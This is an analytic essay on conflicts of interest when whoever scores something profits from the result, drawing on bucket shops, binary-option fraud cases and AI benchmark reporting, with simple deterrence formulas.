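# Conflicts of interest when whoever scores a system profits from the score

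## How a scorer comes to profit from the score

A person or firm trusted to score something honestly has a conflict of interest if it gains more from some results than from others. The clearest cases come from finance, where certain brokers took the other side of their customers' bets and also decided whether those bets had won. Rating agencies, auditors and publishers of financial benchmarks have faced less obvious versions. Companies that build AI models also face a conflict when they report how well those models perform. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) names this conflict as a key challenge in deciding who should write the tests.

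Two businesses that offer almost the same product, the binary option, show how the conflict arises. A binary option is a contract that pays a fixed sum if a yes/no condition holds at expiry (for example, that a stock index is higher at 4 p.m. than at 9:30 a.m.) and little or nothing if it does not.

Nadex, a US exchange, matches one trader in such contracts with another. According to Nadex's *Who is on the other side of my trade?*, neither the exchange nor its employees trade there. Its income comes from fees. Under Nadex's published standard schedule, each side pays one dollar per contract to open a position, and the winning side pays one more dollar at settlement, the step that fixes the outcome and credits the money. If two members hold a contract to expiry, the exchange collects three dollars whoever wins.

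SpotFN was a website that sold binary options to Americans between 2012 and 2016. "The funds that the customers lost, SpotFN gained," the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018) wrote in its complaint against the owner, Mark Suleymanov. Suleymanov also controlled the software that set how often customers won, and according to the complaint, he admitted in an email that he used it against them after they had deposited money. On the day it filed the case, the SEC (2018) announced that he had agreed to a permanent injunction and that the court would decide the monetary remedies.

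Like SpotFN, an exchange decides who won. Robinhood's *How prediction markets are structured* explains that an exchange writes the exact wording of a contract and the rules for resolving it, and ultimately determines how the contract settles. But only SpotFN made more money from one answer than from the other.

Real exchanges are more complicated than the three-dollar example. One of the market makers on Nadex (firms that agree to stand ready to trade) is an affiliate of the exchange and may take the other side of a customer's trade. Nadex points to rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, that bar it from giving the affiliate any advantage over other market makers. Market makers can also pay different fees from ordinary members. In a 2020 filing, Nadex listed the market makers' fees as 50 cents to trade and 50 cents to settle in the money. With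 ordinary members paying one dollar for each, the exchange collects $2.50 if the member wins and $2.00 if the market maker wins. The extra 50 cents gives the exchange a reason to favour the customer, but the affiliate's winnings are much larger and give it a stronger reason to favour the affiliate.

### Four points of control

Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* describes a hypothetical event contract on whether more than 8 inches of snow will fall in New York City on March 15, 2026. An event contract is a binary option on a real-world event. One participant buys "yes" from another for 75 cents. If ten inches fall, the buyer receives the fixed payout, say one dollar. The seller is the buyer's counterparty, the party on the other side of the trade, and gains what the buyer loses.

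The outcome of the contract is its score. The word covers any result that decides money or standing, so a credit rating, an AI benchmark result and an auditor's opinion are scores too. The feed is the data from which somebody computes the score, here the snowfall reading. The settings are the rules and parameters that turn the feed into a score, whether published or hidden: the 8-inch threshold, the date, the choice of weather station. The scorer is the party that produces the score or can change it, and its stake is what it gains or loses when the score changes. With X for the feed and t for the settings,

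S = g(X, t)

where g is the procedure that turns one into the other. For the snow contract, g gives 1 if X is greater than t and 0 otherwise. With X = 10 and t = 8, the score is 1 and "yes" wins.

A scorer that wants a different answer can change the feed, by entering 7 inches where the gauge showed 10 or by switching to a gauge in a drier part of town. It can also leave the feed alone and change the settings. The *CFTC/SEC Investor Alert* relays complaints that binary-option platforms extended the countdown to expiry until winning trades became losing ones. A platform that does this uses a genuine price but changes the result by choosing when to read it.

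The choice of which results to report requires no false number anywhere. A scorer runs the same test many times, or tests many near-identical versions of a product, and publishes the best. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, give the usual approximation for the gain. If N trials scatter around a true value μ with standard deviation σ, the best of them comes out on average near

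μ + σ√(2 ln N).

The approximation is too high when N is small. For 20 trials it gives 2.45 standard deviations above the true value, while the exact figure for normally distributed scores is about 1.87. If a test's results have a standard deviation of 2 points, someone who runs it 20 times and reports the best result can expect a score nearly 4 points above the true value, even if every run is honest.

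Control of the record differs in that it comes after the score and need not alter it. The SEC alleged that customers could see their balances and trade histories only on SpotFN's websites, and lost all access to these records when the sites went offline in early 2016. Without X and t, nobody can recompute g(X, t), so a customer who suspects a false result has nothing to check it against.

Yes/no contracts make it unusually tempting to tamper with the feed and the settings. On a contract with an 8-inch cut-off, a reading of 7.9 inches when 8.1 fell is off by about 2.5 percent, well within the error people expect of a snow gauge, but it moves the whole dollar from one side to the other. The same problem affects anything with a cut-off, including a credit rating at the edge of investment grade or a leaderboard with two models almost level at the top.

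### When distortion pays

Let w be the money a scorer makes for each point by which the score moves in its favour, and D the number of points by which it moves the score. Its gain is w times D. Against that stands an expected penalty of q times F, where q is the chance that someone detects the distortion and F is the penalty that follows. Distortion pays when

wD > qF.

This applies the standard economic account of law-breaking to scores. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people offend when the expected utility of doing so exceeds that of using their time and resources elsewhere. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, calculates that a one-in-ten chance of a 1,000-dollar fine deters, to a first approximation, as much as a sure cost of 100 dollars.

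Suppose each point on a test is worth $1,000 to the scorer, the scorer can shift the result by 5 points, and the penalty for being caught is $40,000. Shifting the result gains the scorer $5,000, so the penalty deters only if the chance of detection is greater than 12.5 percent (5,000 / 40,000). At 10 percent, the expected penalty is $4,000 and the scorer comes out $1,000 ahead on average.

For a broker on the other side of its customers' trades, w is easy to work out. *Product Intervention Analysis* (2018), by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, gives the example of an option that costs 100 euros and pays 180 if it wins. At even odds the average payout is 90 euros, so a provider that is the customer's counterparty keeps 10 euros on average without cheating. ESMA found that providers were generally the counterparty for retail customers. Each percentage point off the customer's chance of winning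 adds an average of 1.80 euros per option to the provider's profit. A company can also have a stake in trades it isn't a party to. The SEC's *Complaint* (2021) against Spot Option, a supplier of trading software, alleged that its brokers paid it a monthly fee generally based on customers' deposits minus the money returned to them, so the supplier gained when customers failed to get their money out.

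The 12.5 percent threshold applies if a scorer who is caught pays the fine but keeps the gain. If detection also cancels the gain, the threshold is lower. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, a 2026 paper on automated agents that must justify their proposals to an auditor, derives the condition for this case, including any extra cost of preparing the false report. Without that cost, the scorer stays honest when q(wD + F) is at least wD. With the same numbers, the threshold is 5,000/45,000, or about 11 percent.

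A worse defect of a fixed penalty is that it adds no deterrent against larger offenses. Stigler's example is a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars and so "had just as well take $5,000." If the fine stays at $40,000 and the scorer shifts the result by 20 points, only a chance of detection above 50 percent will deter. Beyond 40 points, no chance of detection is enough, because the gain exceeds the fine even when the scorer is certain to be caught. The chance of detection q and the fine F therefore have to rise with the distortion D. q rises somewhat on its own, since people look harder at large anomalies. Repetition also makes detection more likely. If each distortion carries an independent 5 percent chance of detection, a scorer who tries it 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of being caught at least once. Stigler concludes that the offender does best with a few large attempts.

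The formula also treats q and F as interchangeable, so cutting the chance of detection to a tenth and raising the fine tenfold leaves deterrence unchanged. But Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of conviction has more effect than the size of the punishment. If they are right, raising the fine would not fully make up for inspecting less.

### Noise, cramming and bias

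Scores are often wrong for reasons unrelated to anyone's stake. Honest measurement error falls on either side of the truth and shrinks as the test gets longer. In the simulation that Dave and colleagues built, the variance of a measured score is inversely proportional to the number of test items, so four times as many items halve the typical error. Bias from a scorer's stake shifts the score in the direction that benefits the scorer, and a 5-point shift remains 5 points however many items the test has.

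Telling them apart in a single case can be impossible. *Truth and Deception* (2026), a formal model of misreporting, concludes that an enforcer who sees only the reports, and never learns the true state of affairs, cannot separate strategic misreporting from innocent noise in the language. In the incentive condition, q therefore depends heavily on whether an outsider can ever observe the truth. A customer who suspects a false share price can look the price up elsewhere, but someone who doubts a result on a secret test must look for a pattern over many results, such as errors that nearly always favour the scorer.

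Cramming is a different problem because it lies with the party being measured. A model trained on a benchmark's questions will do well on them through memorisation, which *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) calls data contamination. The scorer may be honest, with a genuine feed, the published settings and a correctly computed score, but the high score no longer means what readers take it to mean. The usual defence, keeping the questions secret, is imperfect. When Dave and colleagues moved their simulated benchmarks from public to private questions, the gap between scores and user satisfaction shrank on most of them and widened on a few. Secrecy also gives the scorer more control over the feed, which can make a conflict of interest harder to police. A company that both trains and scores a model can cram the model and manipulate the scoring.

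A scorer can have a conflict of interest without cheating. The standard definition, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, covers circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on a judgment, whether or not that influence occurs. Bias can also be unintentional. In the experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), participants appeared to believe their own slanted valuations. A penalty aimed at deliberate bias will therefore not prevent all bias.

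### Three families of remedy

The inequality suggests three remedies. A rule can reduce temptation by removing the scorer's stake (w) or the discretion that lets the scorer move the result (D), or it can strengthen deterrence by raising the expected penalty for trying (qF). Medicine has arrived at much the same list of dangers. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article on conflicts among the writers of treatment guidelines, reports the Institute of Medicine's view that the likelihood of undue influence depends on the value of the secondary interest, the scope of the relationship and the extent of the professional's discretion.

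Removing the stake is the most thorough of these. When w is zero, wD is zero for every D, so the scorer gains nothing by cheating even if nobody is watching. An exchange that only matches traders comes close to this. For AI, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that companies fund evaluations without choosing their evaluator, which would weaken the link between a lenient result and the next contract. But a scorer can still acquire a stake indirectly, as the affiliated market maker at Nadex shows.

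When the scorer has to keep a stake in the result, a rule can still reduce the scorer's discretion, D. The scorer fixes the settings and names the data source before anyone bets or takes the test, someone else supplies the data, and the report includes every result, even the bad ones. This works well for snowfall but less well for a credit rating or an audit opinion, because buyers of those are paying for judgment, which requires discretion.

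Both approaches often take the form of a structural separation, a rule that assigns two functions to different parties. Disclosure is weaker because it only tells people that one party performs both. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines private AI leaderboards whose operators may also sell services to the developers they rank, suggests that such operators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement." Such a statement does not change w or D. It may raise q a little by showing outsiders where to look, and it lets readers discount the score if they know by how much.

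Raising qF through records, inspections and penalties is the easiest remedy to adopt because it leaves the business as it is. It also needs the most upkeep, because a penalty that is large enough for one stake may be too small for a larger one. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models firms that spend effort on tilting the design of AI benchmarks towards their own strengths, and finds that the return on this effort rises with the stakes attached to the scores and with how open the design is to influence. In the invented example, if the value of a point rises from 1,000 to 2,000 dollars, the same 40,000-dollar fine deters only when the chance of detection exceeds 25 percent.

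## Bucket shops: brokers that bet against their customers on another market's prices

Between about 1880 and 1915, Americans could bet a few dollars on share and grain prices in storefronts called bucket shops. A customer appeared to be buying stock or wheat through a broker, but the shop never sent the order to an exchange. It took the other side of the trade itself, a practice called bucketing, so it gained whatever the customer lost.

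Unlike SpotFN, which ran on its owner's software, a bucket shop relied on prices set by other people. It got them from the ticker, a telegraph that printed exchange prices on paper tape. The first shops opened in New York in 1877, ten years after Edward Calahan invented the ticker, and leased tickers on the same terms as brokers (Hochfelder, *Where the Common People Could Speculate*, 2006). They left no business records, so nobody knows how many there were. Anti-gambling reformers estimated 5,000 in 1890 (Hochfelder, *Partners in Crime*), but *How bucket shops got America into the stock market*, Hochfelder's later article for InvestmentNews (2013), gives a figure of several hundred at the turn of the century.

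### From the ticker to the wipe-out

*Reminiscences of a Stock Operator* (Lefevre, 1923) describes the routine at the counter. A customer handed a clerk a deposit, called the margin, and named a stock. The clerk took the last price from the tape or the quotation board and wrote it, with the time, on a ticket that looked much like a broker's report. To close the trade, the customer brought the ticket back, the clerk wrote down the latest price, and the cashier paid out. But if the price first moved far enough against the customer to use up the margin, the trade closed automatically and the ticket became worthless.

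A federal judge found the same arrangement at a Louisville firm that took bets on Chicago grain prices. In *Bryant and Another v. Western Union Tel. Co* (Circuit Court, D. Kentucky, 1883), Judge Barr noted that the firm itself took the other side of every deal, and that a customer could lose no more than the margin. The firm deducted a quarter of a cent per bushel from winning trades as a "commission." Barr rejected that word because the firm had bought nothing on anyone's behalf, and he called the deduction the odds that the customer gave the firm in a wager.

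Hochfelder describes a typical trade at Haight & Freese, a chain with about 70 branches. The customer "buys" ten shares at $50, or $500 worth of stock, and puts down a 3 percent margin of $15. If the ticker price falls to $48.50, the shop keeps the $15. If it rises to $53 and the customer closes the trade, the shop returns the $15 and pays another $30 from its own funds, less charges.

The thin margin made wipe-outs frequent, but by itself it gave the shop no advantage. Suppose the price is as likely to rise as to fall at every step, and the customer plans to cash in at $53. The price will reach $48.50 before $53 two times out of three, so the customer loses $15 twice for every $30 win and breaks even. With a 10 percent margin, the minimum on the New York Stock Exchange, the limit would be $45. The customer would then lose only three times in eight, but would lose $50 each time and still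 break even.

Charges shifted the odds in the bucket shop's favor. Haight & Freese's commission was 0.125 percent, and in *Weiss v. Haight & Freese Co* (U.S. District Court, District of Massachusetts, 1906) a customer's widow alleged that the firm charged it on both the pretended purchase and the pretended sale. On $500 of stock, the two commissions come to about $1.25, more than 8 percent of the $15 at risk. She also alleged that the firm charged interest on loans it had never made.

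A shop could therefore make money with honest prices, and Lefevre's narrator says an honestly run shop was "tremendously profitable." But most customers bet on rising prices, so in a strong market they could all win at once. The shop then had to pay them itself, whereas a broker that had executed their orders would have been indifferent to their gains.

### Tilting the result with a genuine price

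The crudest defence was to refuse customers who won. The narrator of Lefèvre's *Reminiscences of a Stock Operator* describes one shop after another turning him away, until the only one left added a premium to his purchase price. With a one-point premium, a stock quoted at 90 went onto his ticket at 91⅛ instead of 90⅛. The shop changed his terms openly and left the quoted prices alone. The book is weak evidence for any particular incident, since it is a novelised life of the speculator Jesse Livermore, and the annotated edition by Lefèvre and Markman presents it as a "fictionalized account." Hochfelder reports that shops in Boston, New York, St. Louis and Hoboken banned Livermore, but his source is a modern biography.

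Delayed prices were harder for a customer to spot. If the tape already shows $51 while the board in the customers' room still shows $50, the shop can refuse anyone who wants to buy and accept anyone who wants to sell. Hochfelder, again citing the Livermore biography, says some shops held back quotations for several minutes. He also has firmer evidence from archives that in 1887 the vice president of the New York Stock Exchange found one chain receiving prices several minutes before the regular ticker service. This shows that the chain could have cheated in this way, but not that it did.

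A shop could also choose which price to use. The order form reproduced in the *Weiss* complaint let Haight & Freese close a customer's stock trade without notice, on any exchange or by private sale, once the margin fell below half a percent of the stock's par value. This discretion over when and where to close a trade gave the firm considerable control over the result. The widow also alleged that the firm had manipulated the whole account to show a loss. Her husband had paid in $5,380 over about two and a half years, and after his death the firm gave her $160. These are one side's allegations, though they are specific and she made them in court.

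The most ingenious method was to trade on the real exchange in order to move the printed price. Suppose 200 customers each hold ten shares bought at $50 on a $15 margin, and the stock now stands at $49. If they all cashed in, the shop would owe them $5 each, or $1,000 in total. Instead, it has a broker on the exchange sell 300 shares at falling prices until the tape prints $48.50. This wipes out the customers' margins, and the shop keeps the $1,000. If the price recovers to $49 and the shop buys back the 300 shares, it loses at most 50 cents on each, or $150 plus brokerage. A customer who checked the tape would find a real trade at $48.50.

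Newspapers called a sudden drop and recovery of this kind a "bucket-shop drive." The drive in Lefevre's book pushes the price up instead, against customers who have bet on a fall. The narrator has bet against 3,500 shares of a sugar company at 105¼. With the price at 103, he gets uneasy and closes his trades, and moments later the tape shows 108. The price falls back at once, but the other customers who had bet against the stock have lost their margins.

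Hochfelder treats such trades, which he calls wash sales, as an ordinary part of the business. His sources on how the shops operated are a 1905 New York court case, a 1908 article in a magazine called the *Ticker*, a muckraking series by the journalist Merrill Teague, and Lefevre. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for delayed quotations, and the exchanges' discipline of their own members adds to it. The Chicago Board of Trade, the main grain exchange, expelled five members in 1900, two of them vice presidents, for connections to bucket shops. But a connection could have meant supplying quotations or moving prices, and Hochfelder only presumes that the bucket-shop orders brokers later refused were meant to move prices. It seems safe to say that the practice existed, but nobody can now establish how often shops used it or how much of their profit it explains.

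### The fight over the quotations

During the 1880s most states banned trades in stocks and commodities that the parties did not intend to settle by delivery. An 1887 Illinois statute made it an offence to keep a place for the "pretended buying or selling" of shares or grain, with a fine of $200 to $500 and six months in jail for a second offence. Shops elsewhere had customers sign slips agreeing to take or make delivery, and Hochfelder finds that judges accepted the slips as proof that the business was lawful.

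The bans targeted gambling. A trade's legality depended on whether anyone intended to deliver the wheat, not on who took the other side of the bet or who chose the closing price. This made the bans a poor remedy for a conflict of interest and also a threat to the exchanges, where few trades ended in delivery.

The Chicago Board of Trade instead tried to cut off the bucket shops' supply of prices. In November 1882 its directors allowed prices to be reported from the floor only on condition that nobody pass them to businesses that posted them in order to trade on them. When Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, withdrew the Louisville firm's ticker, the firm won an injunction in a state court. Barr dissolved the injunction in the *Bryant* case. He held that the Board could choose who received its prices, and that a court of equity should not protect gambling in any event, even though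 Kentucky had not made this kind a crime.

A critical note published with Barr's opinion argued that the Board was serving the public and could not discriminate unreasonably. It quoted Murray Tuley, an Illinois judge who had concluded that the Board was trying to put down "competition, not immorality." Over the next twenty years, by Hochfelder's account, the courts mostly agreed with Tuley. In 1889 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the Board had to supply its continuous prices either to everyone who wanted them or to nobody. The Board tried supplying nobody from 1890 to 1892. Few shops closed, because they could use another exchange's prices or get Chicago's secretly, and the Board's own members lost clients to rival exchanges.

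Western Union also made money from the bucket shops. An 1890 estimate put its income from just seven Chicago chains at almost $1 million a year. The company accepted the Board's terms in 1901, after the Board had started building its own telegraph network. From then on, anyone who wanted the quotations had to pass an investigation and sign a contract with the Board and the telegraph company.

C. C. Christie's company in Kansas City refused to sign and got the prices anyway. The Board sued, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled against the Board in *Christie Grain & Stock Co. v. Board of Trade of Chicago* (1903). The judges found that at least 85 percent of the trades on the Board's own floor fell under the Illinois bucket-shop law, and they refused to help a plaintiff without "clean hands." Another appeals court sided with the Board in a parallel case.

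In *Board of Trade v. Christie Grain & Stock Co.* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court decided both cases for the Board, with three justices dissenting. Justice Holmes wrote that the Board's collection of quotations "stands like a trade secret." The Board could share it with many people under contract without losing its rights, and a court could bar outsiders from getting it by inducing someone to break that contract. Holmes wrote that this would hold even if the trades behind the prices were illegal, because statistics of crime are property like any other statistics.

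Holmes did not think the members' trades were illegal. Suppose member A sells 5,000 bushels of May wheat to B, B sells the same amount to C, C to D, and D back to A. Delivering the wheat would only return it to A, so the members cancel the contracts and pay the differences in price. If A sold at 90 cents and bought at 93, A pays $150. Holmes held that a set-off of this kind "is in legal effect a delivery." He distinguished it from a contract made on the understanding that the parties will only ever pay the difference, which is what a bucket-shop ticket was.

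The Court decided who owned the feed, not whether Christie had cheated anyone. The Board had failed to prove that his company even kept a bucket shop, and Holmes called that failure immaterial. The Court also did not discuss the rights of outside customers whose brokers traded in the pits. Two years later, in *Hunt v. New York Cotton Exchange* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1907), it treated the ownership question as settled.

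### Why losing the feed ended the business

A bucket shop had no market of its own to set prices. Few people would have bet on prices the shop invented, since they could check them against another ticker or the next day's newspaper. Old prices put the shop at risk, because any customer who had seen a newer quotation could bet on a result already known. The shop therefore needed a continuous supply of prices that customers believed and that it did not appear to control.

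The *Christie* ruling let the exchanges cut off the bucket shops' supply of quotations, but they still had to find the leaks. In 1909 the Board's investigators uncovered nine Western Union employees in Pittsburgh who had been passing quotations to bucket shops for five years. That same year Congress banned bucket shops in the District of Columbia, which allowed federal prosecutors to pursue chains with offices in Washington. The attorney general reported in 1910 that substantially every shop in the country had closed, but the New York Stock Exchange was still gathering evidence against shops in 1913. By the end of 1915, one of the exchange's officials declared the business dead. Ownership of the quotations and criminal enforcement probably both mattered, since the blackout of 1890 had failed without an enforceable property right, and there were still large chains to prosecute four years after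 *Christie*.

Congress then addressed the problem with a 1921 Act that, according to the CFTC's history, put a tax of 20 cents a bushel on grain futures traded outside approved exchanges. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1922. Congress banned the trades outright that same year, and the Court upheld the ban in 1923.

Congress banned bucketing itself in 1936, in the *Commodity Exchange Act*. Section 4b barred exchange members and their agents and employees from bucketing a customer's futures order, filling it by offset against another customer's order, or knowingly taking the other side without the customer's prior consent. Other sections prohibited wash sales and any trade used to record a price that was not "true and bona fide," and outlawed offices that dealt in futures except through a member of an approved exchange. The state laws had depended on whether the customer wanted to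 receive the wheat, but Section 4b addressed the conflict of interest directly by regulating what a broker could do with an order, as modern rules for brokers and exchanges do.

### The exchanges had a stake as well

Tuley had a point about competition. Hochfelder reports that competition from the shops made exchange memberships much cheaper. By 1888 a New York Stock Exchange seat that had once cost $34,000 sold for $18,000, and a Chicago Board of Trade membership had dropped from $2,500 to $800. Christie called the Board "the biggest bucket shop on earth," and even Teague, who had attacked the shops in four articles, declined to dispute this.

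The shops also took customers that brokers turned away. The New York Stock Exchange's minimum trade was 100 shares, so buying a $50 stock required a margin of $500, compared with $15 at Haight & Freese. As late as 1916, only 80 of the exchange's 600 brokers accepted smaller orders. Some New York shops catered to women who did not want to be seen on Wall Street. Many defenders of the exchanges saw small speculators as the problem, and in 1909 a committee appointed by New York's governor recommended doubling the minimum margin to discourage them.

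This defence works best for customers who knew they were gambling. Ridgway Bowker, a sixty-year-old Philadelphia typesetter, apparently believed he was buying stock when he lost $3,200, most of his retirement savings, at Haight & Freese. Small customers needed someone to execute small orders, but a broker could do that without betting against them. Exchange firms eventually took the business. In April 1916 the *New York Times* reported that thousands of former bucket-shop customers had opened accounts with them, so the campaign against the shops also benefited these firms commercially.

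The exchanges that won the fight over the price feed had financial interests of their own. They sold the quotations, for which Western Union paid the New York Cotton Exchange $13,584 a year, according to the record in *Clarence Hunt v. New York Cotton Exchange*. Members of the Chicago Board also traded for themselves in the pits where the prices formed. Because members were on both sides of every trade, the Board as a whole had less reason than a bucket shop to want one price over another, but an individual member with a large position had a strong reason. As early as 1868 the Board had banned corners, in which a trader buys a commodity and then makes it impossible for the seller to deliver, in order to extort money from him. When Congress confined grain futures to approved exchanges in 1922, it required those exchanges to prevent manipulation and misleading price reports, and to keep records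 of every trade for three years, open to federal inspectors.

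## Binary-option platforms that altered customers' results

The bucket shops closed once the exchanges could keep prices from them, but the websites that sold binary options to the public in the 2010s could buy the prices. Unlike the bucket shops, these websites also had software, which they used to compare the price with the customer's bet and announce who had won.

Much of the public evidence on how binary-option platforms altered customers' results comes from three American cases. One concerns Spot Option, an Israeli software supplier whose clients sold binary options under their own brand names. Spot Option advertised more than 300 such clients, and the SEC alleges that they took the other side of every customer's trade. SpotFN was one of these brands, so Mark Suleymanov evidently used Spot Option's software against his customers. The SEC (2021) sued Spot Option and two former executives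 in April 2021, putting US investors' losses at more than $100 million.

The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) accuses three brothers, David, Jonathan and Joshua Cartu, of running a similar business through BeeOptions and two other brands. They first rented a system the CFTC calls the "Spot Platform," presumably Spot Option's, and switched to their own in September 2015. The remaining case involves Yukom, the Israeli business behind BinaryBook and BigOption, which also used Spot Option's software.

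The Yukom case led to a civil judgment and a criminal conviction. The Spot Option and Cartu complaints contain one side's allegations, though some of the most damaging passages quote the companies' emails.

### Terms that favoured the broker

According to the SEC, Spot Option typically paid customers a profit of 70 to 85 percent of their stake when they won and took 90 to 100 percent of it when they lost. In one screen image that Spot Option gave its clients, a customer could bet $25 at about 9 a.m. on whether the Dubai stock index would be above or below 2099.73 at 9:30. A correct prediction returned $44, a profit of $19, and a wrong one lost the full $25.

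Let G be the gain on a winning trade and L the loss on a losing one, both as fractions of the stake, and let p be the chance of winning. The customer's average result per dollar staked is

pG − (1 − p)L,

which is zero when

p = L / (G + L).

With a gain of 75 percent and a loss of 100 percent, the break-even win rate is 1/1.75, or 57.1 percent. A customer who wins half the time loses 12.5 percent of each stake on average. Other combinations within Spot Option's range give milder or harsher results:

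| Gain on a win | Loss on a loss | Win rate needed to break even | Average loss per $100 staked, winning half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 51.4% | $2.50 |
| 85% | 100% | 54.1% | $7.50 |
| 75% | 100% | 57.1% | $12.50 |
| 70% | 100% | 58.8% | $15.00 |

The SEC says that investors won half their trades on average, about what one would expect from bets on where a price will be in a few minutes or hours. The website disclosed the percentage profit before customers committed to a trade. But call-centre staff worked from Spot Option sales scripts that said most clients made thousands of dollars a month, and few people who hear that will calculate the win rate they need to break even.

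An average loss of 12.5 percent per trade ruined customers because they traded so often. The loss applied to the total amount staked, which the industry called turnover, and customers could stake the same dollars many times. One Spot Option account manager told a client that turnover should be seven to ten times the value of deposits, because that way "[p]eople lose their money very fast." At 12.5 percent, turnover of eight times the deposit costs the whole deposit on average. Another client's turnover was only about four times deposits in one month, enough to take half of them on average. Spot Option called the month "very bad" and told the client to make its customers trade more.

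Spot Option's internal reports, as the SEC describes them, show that customers lost an average of about 72 percent of their principal between January 2014 and September 2017. At an average loss of 12.5 cents per dollar staked, customers would lose that much after staking just under six times their deposit. The published terms and a sales force that kept people trading were enough to produce this loss, so it is not evidence of tampering.

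### Settings that customers could not see

Spot Option also sold a service it called risk management, which it described to clients as "the core of the business." The SEC alleges that Spot Option marked each customer as a low, medium or high risk to the broker, and moved customers who won too much to "high," which made their later trades more likely to lose. Spot Option could change the mark on its own initiative or at a client's request, and the client's staff could see the mark in their customer-management software.

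In April 2014, a Spot Option employee reported that a customer had lost $621 in six days and that "the changes will do the work." In November, another employee wrote to a client about a customer who had won a run of euro-dollar trades on a Friday morning. The employee said the system had already put him on the highest risk level and added, "Let's hope he will keep trading."

The SEC does not explain what the "high" setting did inside the software. The CFTC gives more detail in the Cartu complaint, alleging that someone could change a trade's strike price on the Spot Platform just before expiry, and that Jonathan Cartu or two of his managers typically approved requests to alter results. The CFTC alleges that the brothers' own platform could also change the strike price or the spread, delay a trade's execution, and cap a customer's trades without telling the customer.

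Even small changes of this kind could greatly increase the broker's margin. Suppose a share trades at $100, and its movement over the life of a short option follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cents. A customer betting on a rise has an even chance of winning. If the software secretly requires a rise of more than one cent, that chance falls to about 42 percent. The customer's average loss on a $100 stake, which is the broker's margin, then roughly doubles from $12.50 to about $26. Delay can have the same effect. If the software holds a "buy" order for two seconds and fills it only after the price has risen, the customer starts from a higher price and needs a further rise to win.

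When a bucket shop moved prices on the real exchange against its customers, it spent money, left a public record and affected every customer with the same position. A binary-option platform could change the odds for one customer at no cost and without leaving a record on any exchange.

The platform could also change results in the customer's favour. In October 2014, according to the SEC, an employee of one client asked for an investor to be put on low risk until more money came in. Another employee wrote the same day that an investor on low risk would "need to put more money." Spot Option's sales scripts also made use of customers' wins. In one, for a customer who had made 50 percent in two days, the salesperson was to project this to 600 percent a month and suggest a deposit ten times as large.

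A broker can profit by letting new customers win at first. Suppose the "low" setting lets a new customer win 65 percent of trades, gaining 75 percent of the stake on each win and losing all of it on each loss. The customer makes an average of 13.75 percent per trade, so 20 trades of $25 cost the broker about $69. If those wins persuade the customer to deposit another $5,000, and the customer then loses the reported average of 72 percent of it, the broker takes in $3,600.

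Brokers also had a reason not to keep every customer on "high." In June 2015, one broker asked Spot Option to take a customer off that setting "because we are getting too many losses and looks bad." The broker wanted the customer to deposit again, and people are less willing to do that after losing every trade.

The Yukom case offers better evidence that such settings existed, because one of the business's owners, Yakov Cohen, agreed to a finding about them when he settled with the regulator. The CFTC's *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) includes the finding that people acting at his direction used risk settings on certain customers. The "low" setting let customers win more trades than they lost, to bring in further deposits, and the "high" setting forced them to lose what remained. A defendant who settles has reasons to accept a regulator's wording,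 and the findings bind only Cohen, but he had also pleaded guilty to conspiracy in a parallel criminal case.

### Why genuine prices did not help

The SEC says Spot Option bought data feeds from NASDAQ showing the market prices of US shares and indices, and used them in selling its options. It therefore did not need to invent share prices. Spot Option's founder, Pini Peter, helped negotiate the first contract with NASDAQ, which is not a defendant.

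In the notation S = g(X, t), the price feed X could be entirely accurate while the platform chose the settings t (the strike price, the spread and the moment of execution) separately for each customer. A cautious customer who compared the website's price with the price on a financial news page would have found that they matched and would probably have trusted the site more, although the comparison checked only the feed and not the settings.

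The SEC's account shows that Spot Option bought genuine data, but not that it settled every option against that data. The CFTC's Cartu complaint also leaves some doubt about how options were settled. It defines "strike price" as the price at expiry, whereas most people use the term for the level that the market price has to beat. The brothers' staff therefore changed either that level or, on the CFTC's definition, the platform's own record of the price at expiry. Either change was possible even if NASDAQ's figures arrived correctly. Using an independent price supplier removed only one way to cheat, because the platform still worked out the results from those prices and nobody outside it could watch that step.

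### Winnings that customers could not withdraw

A winning bet on these platforms only changed the balance shown on the customer's screen. The CFTC alleges that the Cartu trades were only book entries and that no money moved between accounts when an option expired. The broker still had to pay when a customer asked to withdraw the balance, and the "bonus" delayed that payment.

A customer who accepted a bonus could not withdraw anything, including the original deposit, before reaching a set trading volume. On the Cartu brands, this was typically 30 times the sum of the bonus and the accompanying deposit. In the CFTC's example, a $5,000 bonus on a $10,000 deposit required $450,000 of trading (30 × $15,000). The bonus was a book entry, so it cost the broker nothing unless the customer reached that volume.

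Applying Spot Option's payout terms to this requirement illustrates its effect. The terms and the requirement come from separate cases, but the Cartu brands advertised similar returns of 60 to 85 percent. At an average loss of 12.5 percent, a customer would lose $56,250 on $450,000 of trading, nearly four times the $15,000 in the account. On average, the account would be empty after $120,000 of trading, little more than a quarter of the requirement.

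A customer who staked $150 at a time would need 3,000 trades, and the chance of finishing them with money left is less than one in a hundred million. Larger stakes help a little, because fewer trades leave more room for luck. At $1,500 a trade, the chance is still under 4 percent, and it would be lower still if it counted the customers who would run out of money before the last trade.

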